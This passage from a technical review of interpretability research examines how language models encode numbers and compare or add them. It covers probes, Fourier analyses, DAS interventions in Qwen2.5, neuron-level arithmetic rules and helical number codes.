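where m, u and v are directions at right angles to each other. Leaving out everything else, 32 has the coordinates (1.51, 0.31, 0.95), 33 has (1.52, −0.31, 0.95) and 42 has (1.62, 0.31, 0.95). Along the magnitude line, 33 is the closest to 32. In overall distance, 42 is much closer (0.12 compared with 0.62), because it has the same last digit. A researcher who trains a probe for size will find a line in this state, and one who trains a probe for digits will find a circle. PCA will favour whichever code varies more over the chosen numbers.

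The codes can also make up for each other's weaknesses. If the circle shows that a number ends in 2, the magnitude line only has to be precise enough to distinguish 32 from 22 and 42. So the poor precision that Zhu and colleagues found on the magnitude line doesn't mean that the model represents the number only roughly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder designed to combine such codes by adding periodic features, a logarithmic magnitude term and a sign into a single vector.

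A study can easily miss one of the codes. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the magnitude line fitted poorly, and it never did. Of the 26 numbers in that study, 16 end in 0, so it was unlikely to detect a code for the last digit. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the models they studied may have codes other than the digits.

### Readable comparisons and wrong answers

Even if a probe can read a number code, the code may not help the model answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, but were right only 50–70% of the time when the notations differed. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

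The probes did far better. A linear regression on the states of Mistral-7B recovered numbers in both notations with a median error of about 2.3%, but the median error was 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A linear classifier trained on the state at the end of the question picked the larger number in 94–99% of cases, depending on the model.

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models do compare the numbers internally. The classifier alone doesn't establish this, because if the final state contains both logarithms, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other itself. Close pairs are better evidence. When the two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the magnitudes recovered by the regression was no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate than this method on such pairs, so the final state probably contained a comparison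 as well as two rough magnitudes. The classifier had an advantage over the models, though, because it learned from many labelled pairs, while each model got only one worked example.

Part of the gap arises because Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. The models may also use partly separate codes for ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variation when tested on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained only 34% on decimals. The probe that handled both notations was trained on both, so it could have found a direction that fits both codes but that the model never uses.

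To test whether a better internal code improves the answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the comparison task, with and without an extra term in the training objective:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × classifier loss.

The extra term rewards the model for making the larger number easy to read from a late layer. The results, in percent correct, were:

| Model | Probe before tuning | Answers before tuning | Answers after ordinary tuning | Answers after tuning with the extra term |
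|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |

On average, ordinary tuning raised accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and adding a term that rewarded a readable comparison raised it to 94.8%, though one model did slightly worse with the added term. A term that rewarded readable magnitudes instead didn't help.

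Most of the improvement came from ordinary tuning, which suggests that the models mainly needed to learn how to turn information they already had into an answer. The further gain from the extra term is some evidence that the internal comparison matters, but the term also gives the network a second training signal about the right answer, which could improve its answers in other ways. Yuchi and colleagues never changed the code directly while a model was answering, which would have tested whether the models use it.

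### Spikes without a usable code

Researchers often detect waves without a probe, by applying a Fourier transform to all the number embeddings at once. Fu and colleagues compute

F(T) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πin/T),

where e(n) is the embedding of the number n and the sum runs over N numbers, usually 0 to 999. (The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit, which combines the sine and the cosine in one expression.) If the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every T numbers, the terms add up instead of cancelling, and the spectrum has a spike at T.

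Researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system trained on natural text that they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer designs such as Mamba, and the older word-vector systems GloVe and FastText. The spikes appeared even when the researchers replaced each embedding with only the number's frequency in the training text. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so the frequencies rise and fall every ten numbers even without a model.

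Fu and colleagues tested whether the spikes come with a code that a linear probe can read. They trained several kinds of network on the same ten billion tokens of web text, then trained probes to predict each number's last digit from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. The transformer's probe scored 85, which means it got about 87% of last digits right. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from one token to the next, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than chance.

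A theorem in the same paper explains how this is possible. If the embeddings have no power at a period or its overtones, no linear probe can read the remainder. But however strong the power is, there are embeddings from which a linear probe can do hardly better than guess. The proof uses a code with one coordinate. For period 10, it is

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

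With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 32 lies at 10.09, 42 at 10.12 and 33 at 15.09. All numbers that end in 2 lie between 10 and 13, and all that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, so a linear classifier can separate them. With B = 31, the same three numbers lie at 103, 134 and 108. Numbers with different last digits are mixed along the whole line, and the best linear classifier is right about 11% of the time. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. The classifier's accuracy also depends on how widely the numbers scatter around those averages.

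In the LSTM, this scatter was large along the directions that carried the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, reduced the problem and raised kappa for the last digit from chance to 39.

The training text matters as well. Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered data:

| Change to the training data | Kappa for the last digit |
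|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, overall frequencies kept | Chance |

All of these models had nearly the same spikes. Number frequencies alone can produce the spikes, but a readable last digit requires information about which words and numbers occur together. A model's Fourier spectrum therefore can't show that the model has a usable digit code, although many fully trained models do have one. For GPT-2's single-token numbers, kappa for the last digit was 99.9, so the number codes contain at least the last-digit information that a place-value rule would need.

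### Order from word statistics

Even a code that a probe can read well may come from word statistics alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

M(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

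where P(i, j) is the probability that the two occur together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. Training gives the words vectors that reproduce the largest components of this table.

In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the same is roughly true of historical years. Shifting every month by one therefore leaves the table of co-occurrences almost unchanged. A shift moves a wave along without changing its shape, so the table's main components are waves, with the slowest ones largest. For months, which repeat, the two largest components form a circle. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, with faster waves adding ripples. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes mathematically and found close matches in word embeddings and in the internal states of a large language model.

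The slow waves also explain why linear probes work well. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the year from them, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. A magnitude line and a set of waves can therefore describe the same curve. The greater-than grid can also be written as a sum of waves, so a compressed table of comparisons could produce much the same shapes.

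When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". An ordered code therefore doesn't require text that lists the items in order or compares them.

A word embedding has no later layers that could compare or add numbers, but its vectors for years still fall on an ordered curve. We should therefore expect the ordered start years that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 whether its MLPs calculate with magnitude or store a separate answer for each year. The output of one of the circuit's attention heads is also ordered, but any head that copies a year's vector also copies its position on the curve. The order is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates with magnitude, though it isn't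 evidence against it. Karkada and colleagues cite several cases in which models use such geometry, for example to determine where to break a line of text.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of a readable value that a model doesn't appear to use. In LLaMA-2-7B, their probes could read the first number of a sum at every later position in the question, including at ordinary words. When they replaced states in Mistral-7B with states from a question that had a different first number, the answer hardly changed unless the replaced states were at the number itself or at the last token.

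## Intervening on the comparison itself in larger models

Hanna and colleagues found no causal evidence that GPT-2 uses its ordered year codes to compare years. Later studies found such evidence in larger models by changing the model's internal representation of a number's size while it was answering. Several use distributed alignment search (DAS), a version of activation patching that replaces only part of a hidden state.

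### Swapping one direction between two prompts

Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, with one worked example in the prompt to fix the format. Take "The maximum of 99 and 61 is" as the source prompt and "The maximum of 12 and 61 is" as the base prompt. The model normally answers 99 to the source and 61 to the base. The swap has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the model's state after layer 13, above the last digit of 99.
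2. Run the base prompt to the same layer, above the last digit of 12.
3. Move the base state along a single direction u until it is as far along u as the saved state. Leave everything at right angles to u unchanged.
4. Let the model finish the base prompt and record its answer.

If u has length 1, the third step is

new state = base state + [u · (source state − base state)] u.

The swap changes the state along only one of its 3,584 dimensions. If u encoded the natural logarithm of the first number, for example, the state's position along u would go from 2.48 (for 12) to 4.60 (for 99).

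If the model uses the position along u to decide which number is larger, and then copies out the number in that place, then after the swap it should treat the first number as larger than 61 and answer 12, as it did. This is a good test because neither prompt normally leads to 12, and merely carrying 99 across could not have produced that answer.

DAS finds the direction by training. It starts from a random direction, makes the swap on many pairs of prompts, and adjusts the direction so that the predicted answer becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

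IIA = swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer / all swaps.

Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction u on 128 pairs of prompts, and its IIA was 94% on 400 new pairs. Testing on new pairs matters because a direction trained on only 16 pairs worked on all 16, but on just 69% of the new ones.

A variable can also take up more than one direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally as activation patching in a transformed basis. Training finds a rotation of the state that puts the chosen variable into a block of coordinates. The swap replaces that block and then reverses the rotation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect IIA for every variable would mean that every possible swap has the same effect in the model as in the hypothesis.

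Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. In Hindupur's test every swap should change the answer, so a useless direction scores about zero. Other researchers include swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, so a useless direction can score 50%.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

An early study applied DAS to a comparison in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, told the model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four hypotheses about what it works out on the way to its answer:

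| Hypothesis | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the bracket | 70% | about 60% |
| The bracket as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

The result for the lower limit also carried over to other prices. Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on a bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on one from 2.51 to 5.51, where the IIA was 95%.

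Alpaca therefore appears to check the limits separately. But both successful hypotheses are about the outcome of a comparison, and a lookup table would give the same yes or no as a magnitude code. An apparent relation may also really be a set of stored items. For example, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues found a variable for whether one word entails another, but it broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words. To learn how a model compares numbers, researchers also need to intervene on the numbers before the model compares them.

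### How Qwen2.5 finds the larger number

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly compared all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, so the hidden state at a number's last digit is the first with access to the whole number. In a PCA of these states, the numbers lie on a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues could still control the comparison through the single direction u. A number's position along u rises roughly with its logarithm.

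The size along this direction is separate from the digits the model writes. In one test, the source numbers were 71 and 89 and the base numbers were 71 and 52, so the base answer was 71. When the researchers replaced the whole state at the last digit of 52, the model answered 59, with the 5 from its own prompt and the 9 from the source. When they changed only the position along the second number's direction, it answered 52. This second change altered the number's size in the comparison but left its digits intact. A full table that looks up each pair by which numbers it contains shouldn't react to such a change.

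The two numbers come together in layer 14. At the second number's last digit, head 14 of that layer attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies its size across. The copy arrives along a direction v₁, and the second number's size already lies along another direction, v₂. Because the head adds its output to the residual stream, the relevant part of the state becomes

x = f₁(first number) v₁ + f₂(second number) v₂,

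where f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers but not in equal steps. The directions are almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is −0.08), so they span a plane in which each pair of numbers has its own point. A straight line through the plane separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest.

The table shows how often the model wrote exactly the predicted number after different swaps:

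| What the researchers replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Position along u, at the first number | 94% | Not tested |
| Position along v₁, after head 14 | 71% | Not tested |
| Position along v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| Position in the plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81% | 94% |
| A direction in layer 15 for which number is larger | 100% | 65% |

Hindupur and colleagues used PCA to find v₂ because the direction DAS found partly encoded the outcome of the comparison. High IIA alone would not have revealed this. Replacing the whole state at the first number, including its position along u, rarely worked. Even the first digit of the answer was right in only 7% of cases. The score for u therefore doesn't measure how much this state normally contributes.

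They also moved the state around the plane, to the typical positions of pairs made from 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The model's preference for one number or the other changed roughly in parallel with the dividing line. This makes it less likely that the swaps work only between very small and very large numbers.

Qwen compares the numbers in two stages, although a single neuron could in principle read the answer from the plane, since a straight line separates the two cases. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate, so it can be active in one region of the plane and nearly inactive elsewhere. In layer 14, some neurons respond only when the numbers fall within certain ranges, or when the two are close together. Others compare the numbers, but only within a limited region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these outputs and, over the whole range, respond to which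 number is larger. Together they write the result as a flag along one direction.

Hindupur and colleagues selected twelve of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers, six from each, that ranked among the twenty most important both when the first number changed and when the second did. They then repeated the swaps in the plane while holding these twelve neurons at their values from the base prompt. The swaps worked considerably less often, so much of the effect depends on these neurons.

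The same arrangement extends to three numbers. At each new number, the model sets a flag for whether that number is the largest so far, and a head in layer 20 gathers the flags at the end of the prompt. The evidence here is weaker because swaps seldom changed the final answer, so the researchers measured shifts in the logits instead.

### Which parts are general and which are stored

The first half of this mechanism looks like a number representation because none of its steps depends on a particular pair of numbers. Every two-digit number has a position along the same direction, one attention head copies that position regardless of the number, and the model adds the two positions. The swaps also change a number's size without changing its digits, which the erasure experiments on GPT-2 did not do.

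The neurons in layer 14 look more like stored pieces. Training has to set the limits of each neuron's range, and a neuron that covers one range does not contribute to comparing numbers outside it. This is the local comparator mechanism, in which the input is general but the operation is divided among neurons that each cover a limited range.

The neurons' limited ranges could also be a way to read a magnitude code precisely, rather than a sign of memorisation. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 11 are about nine times as far apart as 98 and 99. A neuron that responds steeply enough to separate 98 from 99 would respond very strongly to most other pairs, so a network might do better with different neurons for different parts of the scale. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether the neurons' ranges shift or stretch when the numbers get longer, or whether the model needs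 new neurons. Hindupur and colleagues repeated only the first half of the analysis with three-digit numbers. They found a similar direction at the first number, with an IIA of 86%.

A simpler explanation is still possible, because a code that mainly tracks the tens digit might pass many of the same tests. The interventions used two-digit numbers at least 10 apart, so that the first digit of the answer would show which number the model had chosen. Comparing the tens digits is always enough for such pairs. A code of this kind would not by itself produce a perfect score on all 8,010 pairs. The model also answers correctly for 41 and 49, which share a tens digit, but the swaps don't show how.

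The swaps show that changing these parts is sufficient to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the parts are necessary, since the model may have other ways to compute the same answer when one fails.

### The route from the comparison to the answer

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the comparison circuit in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, using questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". The model answered 99.8% of 1,000 four-digit questions correctly. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1000 to 9999, a model that compared only the first digits and guessed when they were equal would score about 94%, so Qwen must use more than the first digit.

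For each question, they made a second one by swapping the two numbers, which turns a yes into a no. They then patched activity from one question into the other. At the last position of the prompt, heads 5 and 7 of layer 24 had the largest effects, restoring 37% and 20% of the logit difference between the two answers. Head 12 of layer 20 was the main source for both. Head 5 feeds a late neuron that favours "Yes", and head 7 feeds one that favours "No".

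The same two heads ranked highest for numbers with two, four and eight digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a table of pairs could not explain that result. A digit table with a place-value rule could, and the patches had their clearest effect at the first digits of the two numbers. But random eight-digit numbers usually differ in the first digit, so this pattern doesn't show whether the model combines the digits into an overall size.

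Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the two heads create the greater-than signal. They applied PCA to the states at the last position and found that the yes and no questions were mixed before layer 24 and clearly separate after it. When they added the main direction of either head's output back in, the balance between yes and no shifted roughly in proportion to how much they added, and the answer often flipped.

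The heads influence the answer, but they may be passing on a comparison that the model has already made elsewhere. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and Bhardia and colleagues applied PCA only at the last position. Hindupur found that Qwen2.5-7B has its answer by layer 15, at the second number. Bhardia and colleagues found that the leading head at the last position in the same model is in layer 18. This order is consistent with the head carrying a finished answer to the end of the prompt, although the two studies used different questions.

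Other model families may work differently. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B had circuits much like Qwen2.5-3B's. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, yes and no answers were already separate at the last position several layers before the most influential head, and many heads had similar effects. Both of these models scored at least 98% on the same questions, so you can't tell from accuracy which arrangement a model has.

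### Comparing numbers that the model has to remember

To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", a model has to recall two birth years that aren't in the prompt, 1985 and 1987, and then compare them. It has to memorise each year separately, because knowing when one footballer was born doesn't help with another, but it could still use a general method to compare the years. A table of answers for pairs of people is implausible, because 5,000 people make about 12.5 million pairs and hardly any text compares two people chosen at random. The model could still use a table of answers for pairs of years after recalling both.

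Heinzerling and Inui had already shown that researchers can edit such remembered numbers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), they looked for directions in Llama 2's internal states that varied with the number the model gives for a person or place. The model correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As they pushed its state further along one of these directions, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Across 100 people who weren't used to find the directions, the average rank correlation between the size of the push and the year the model gave was 0.84 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

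When Heinzerling and Inui increased the model's internal representation of the population of Zittau, a German town, its answer jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, which are familiar figures for the populations of China and the world. They suggest that the frequency of these numbers in the training text may play a part. A model can therefore have an ordered internal scale and still draw on familiar numbers when it gives a value.

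Their edits also had side effects. Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the year of death, with an average correlation of 0.68. This is partly reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But the edits also affected less closely related properties, and in the 7-billion-parameter model these side effects were nearly as strong as the intended effects (average correlations of 0.53 and 0.65). Heinzerling and Inui think the smaller model may use one general scale from small to large for many properties, while the larger one also has separate scales for some of them.

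*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use these directions to compare numbers. With the best wording, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 75% of questions about birth or death years, but only 56% of questions about which of two places lies further north. The researchers kept the cases the model got right and found the directions that best predicted each person's year. They then shifted the model's internal state for the second person along the leading direction and counted how often its yes-or-no answer changed.

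For birth and death years, pushing along the chosen direction flipped the answer much more often than pushing in a random direction. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years. The pushes worked only in roughly the first half of the layers, which suggests that the model had finished the comparison by then. For latitude, the chosen direction did little better than a random one, possibly because the model's accuracy was close to chance even without a push.

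These results link a remembered number's position on a scale to the outcome of a comparison. But they are less specific than Hindupur's swaps, because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every change of answer as a success. If a push makes the second person's birth year later, it should turn some answers from no to yes and none from yes to no. A count of all flips can't show whether that happened. The size of the push also matters, and the researchers did not test how sensitive the results were to it.

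### Quantities with units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues studied a harder comparison in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The smaller quantity has the larger numeral here, so comparing only the numerals gives the wrong answer.

They measure how close two quantities are with the quantity margin,

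QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger when the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m,

QM = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 = 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04.

The numerals contribute 1.96 towards the first quantity and the units contribute 2 towards the second, so 1.2 m is larger by a margin of 0.04. Qwen3-4B-Base was always right in tests where the margin was between 1 and 2 in either direction. When the margin was below 0.2, meaning one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other, accuracy fell to between 75% and 79%.

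A model could solve the task by converting both quantities to a common scale and comparing the results. It could also compare the numerals and the units separately and then combine the two outcomes. To see which account fits better, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other in thousands of questions. They then tried to predict this preference with linear regressions that had access to different information. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the regressions explained the following shares of the variance:

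| Information in the regression | All questions | Margin of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Exact differences between the numerals' logarithms and between the units' | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |

Near the boundary, two crude yes-or-no cues explained 76% of the variance, while the common-scale magnitudes explained only about 3%. Sasaki and colleagues take this as evidence for a bag of heuristics, meaning a weighted sum of cues that would each give wrong answers if used alone. Cues based on the first digit and the number of digits did much worse, so the model isn't just comparing numerals by their appearance.

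The contrast of 76% with 3% makes the common-scale account look weaker than it is. A regression line fitted to the whole range is almost flat in the narrow band around a margin of zero, so it would poorly predict the sharp change of preference there, even for a perfect model. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the regressions with small neural networks, which can fit a sharp change, the common-scale magnitudes explained 36% of the variance near the boundary, while the numeral and unit differences still explained 74%.

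Some of the 76% may also come from questions in which both quantities have the same unit. In those, the larger numeral always gives the right answer, so a confident correct answer fits the crude cues perfectly. Results for other sets of units are compatible with this. Near the boundary, the crude cues explained between 64% and 76% in all four sets with four units, but did worse than a constant guess in the one set with eight, which mixes metric and imperial lengths. One possible reason is that identical units should come up less often in that set. Another is that a yes-or-no cue treats a metre and a yard, which differ by 9%, the same as a kilometre and an inch.

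Sasaki and colleagues then used DAS to test whether the model's states contain these variables in a form that affects its answers. Each swap took the numeral difference from one source prompt and the unit difference from another, and the predicted answer depended on the sign of their sum. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so chance was 50%. With the same set of prompts and target answers for every hypothesis, the average IIA over three layers was:

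| Variables in the swap | IIA |
|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Numeral difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Each numeral and each unit separately | 77.7% |

Swapping the differences worked best in every model and set of units. Exchanging the sources for the two variables or using random rotations reduced the IIA to about 50%.

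This result favours separate comparisons of numerals and units, but it doesn't show that those comparisons are crude. A model that calculates both differences accurately and adds them gets the quantity margin and always answers correctly. The evidence for crude cues comes from the regressions. The common-scale variables also scored far above chance, so the model's states may contain some common-scale information too. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods compare candidate explanations without identifying the actual computation or ruling out alternatives, and that exact and heuristic methods may coexist in one model.

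### Why both accounts can be right

Hindupur's model places numbers on a shared scale and compares them without error, while Sasaki's models seem to rely on rough cues. Comparing the numerals is the whole task when the numbers are bare, but when they have units, the model also has to weigh the result against a second one.

The errors near the boundary probably come from that weighing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can tell 98 from 99, whose logarithms differ by only 0.004, while Qwen3-4B-Base makes mistakes on quantities whose margin is many times larger. These are different models, but the numeral code itself is unlikely to be so much less precise in the newer one. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar contrast in models that compared numbers perfectly within one notation but did little better than chance across two.

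Hindupur's flag suggests how precision could be lost, because it records which number is larger but not by how much. If a model had only such a flag for 110 and 1.2 and another for centimetres and metres, the flags would favour different answers. The model could not then use the fact that the units differ by more than the numbers do (2 against 1.96 on a base-10 log scale). It must also have some rough information about the size of each difference, because it reliably gets questions such as 5 cm or 2 m right, where the cues also conflict but the margin is large. Neurons that respond to limited ranges could supply this information, since a sum of their outputs would separate small differences from large ones.

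No study has yet looked for both mechanisms in the same model. A direct test would find the numeral directions using bare numbers, then make the same swaps in questions with units. If the swaps reverse the answer only when they change which numeral is larger, the model is passing on little more than which numeral is larger. If changing 110 to 130 in the comparison with 1.2 m also reverses the answer, the model is using the size of the difference as well.

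## What neurons do in arithmetic, and whether tasks share them

Researchers have studied individual neurons more closely in addition and subtraction than in comparison. A model only needs the order of 45 and 32 to tell which is greater, but to add them it has to choose 77 over hundreds of other candidates, so a rough sense of size isn't enough.

### Neurons that vote for an answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 – 68 =". To find the circuit, they replaced activity in the model with activity from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =" and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

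They then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and computed

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged),

where the score is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. This doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the problems right, because a circuit that ranks the right answer a close second also scores nearly 1.

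The circuit needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of these late layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each one fires across all pairs of numbers, and many of the plots had a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fire when the first number is even or in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information on to later layers rather than favouring particular answers.

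None of these rules is enough to find the answer, but a few of them together can be. Suppose that four neurons each favour one kind of result:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | From 140 to 165 | Even | Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 153 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 160 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
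| 168 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

No other number gets all four votes. The real model has many more voters, and their votes differ in strength.

Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activate each neuron most with the prompts that a given rule should cover, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was above 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The threshold is lenient. The researchers also chose the rules by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise.

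The labels predict which neurons matter for which problems. When the researchers switched off all neurons with a given rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further because several rules support each answer, and because some neurons fail to fire on problems that their rule should cover. In a second test, switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem hurt performance much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply.

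The model's mistakes also don't seem to come from missing entries in a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 covers about 26,000 of the 500,500 subtractions that Llama 3 can write with single-token numbers and a non-negative result. That is far too many for the neuron to be a table entry for one pair, but we can't infer from the range what kind of input it uses. Neurons in Llama 3, like those in Qwen2.5, multiply two weighted sums. If the model's state contains the sizes of both numbers, a and b, one sum could measure a − b − 149.5 and the other 180.5 − (a − b). Their product is positive only when the result is between 150 and 180. The neuron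 could therefore be doing a single step of a calculation with magnitudes, even though it looks like a memorised range rule. The limits of the range would still have to come from training.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined copies of Pythia saved during training, one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each point, the neurons that kept their rule until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all rule-following neurons. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of another mechanism. The search began at step 23,000 because the model was poor at arithmetic before then, so a small table of common sums could have formed and disappeared earlier.

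### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nearly the same models, and described addition as a single procedure. They started from the code for each number, which they modelled with nine quantities:

helix(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)].

The nine quantities are the number itself and a pair of waves for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted to the data, places them in the model's much larger state. A line combined with one circle gives a spiral, hence the name.

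To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they ran it on an addition with a wrong first number and then pasted in a description of the right one. The table shows how much the logit of the right answer rose:

| What they pasted in | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's actual state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The main PCA directions | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in n | 3.09 |

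The helix therefore accounts for 86% of the effect of the full state. The line adds little, perhaps because the circle with period 100 already gives the size of any number below 100. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit arbitrary data.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 32 + 45, it works like this:

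| Period | Angle for 32 | Angle for 45 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 72° | 180° | 252° | It ends in 7 |
| 100 | 115.2° | 162° | 277.2° | It is 77 or 177 |

The line then separates 77 from 177. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

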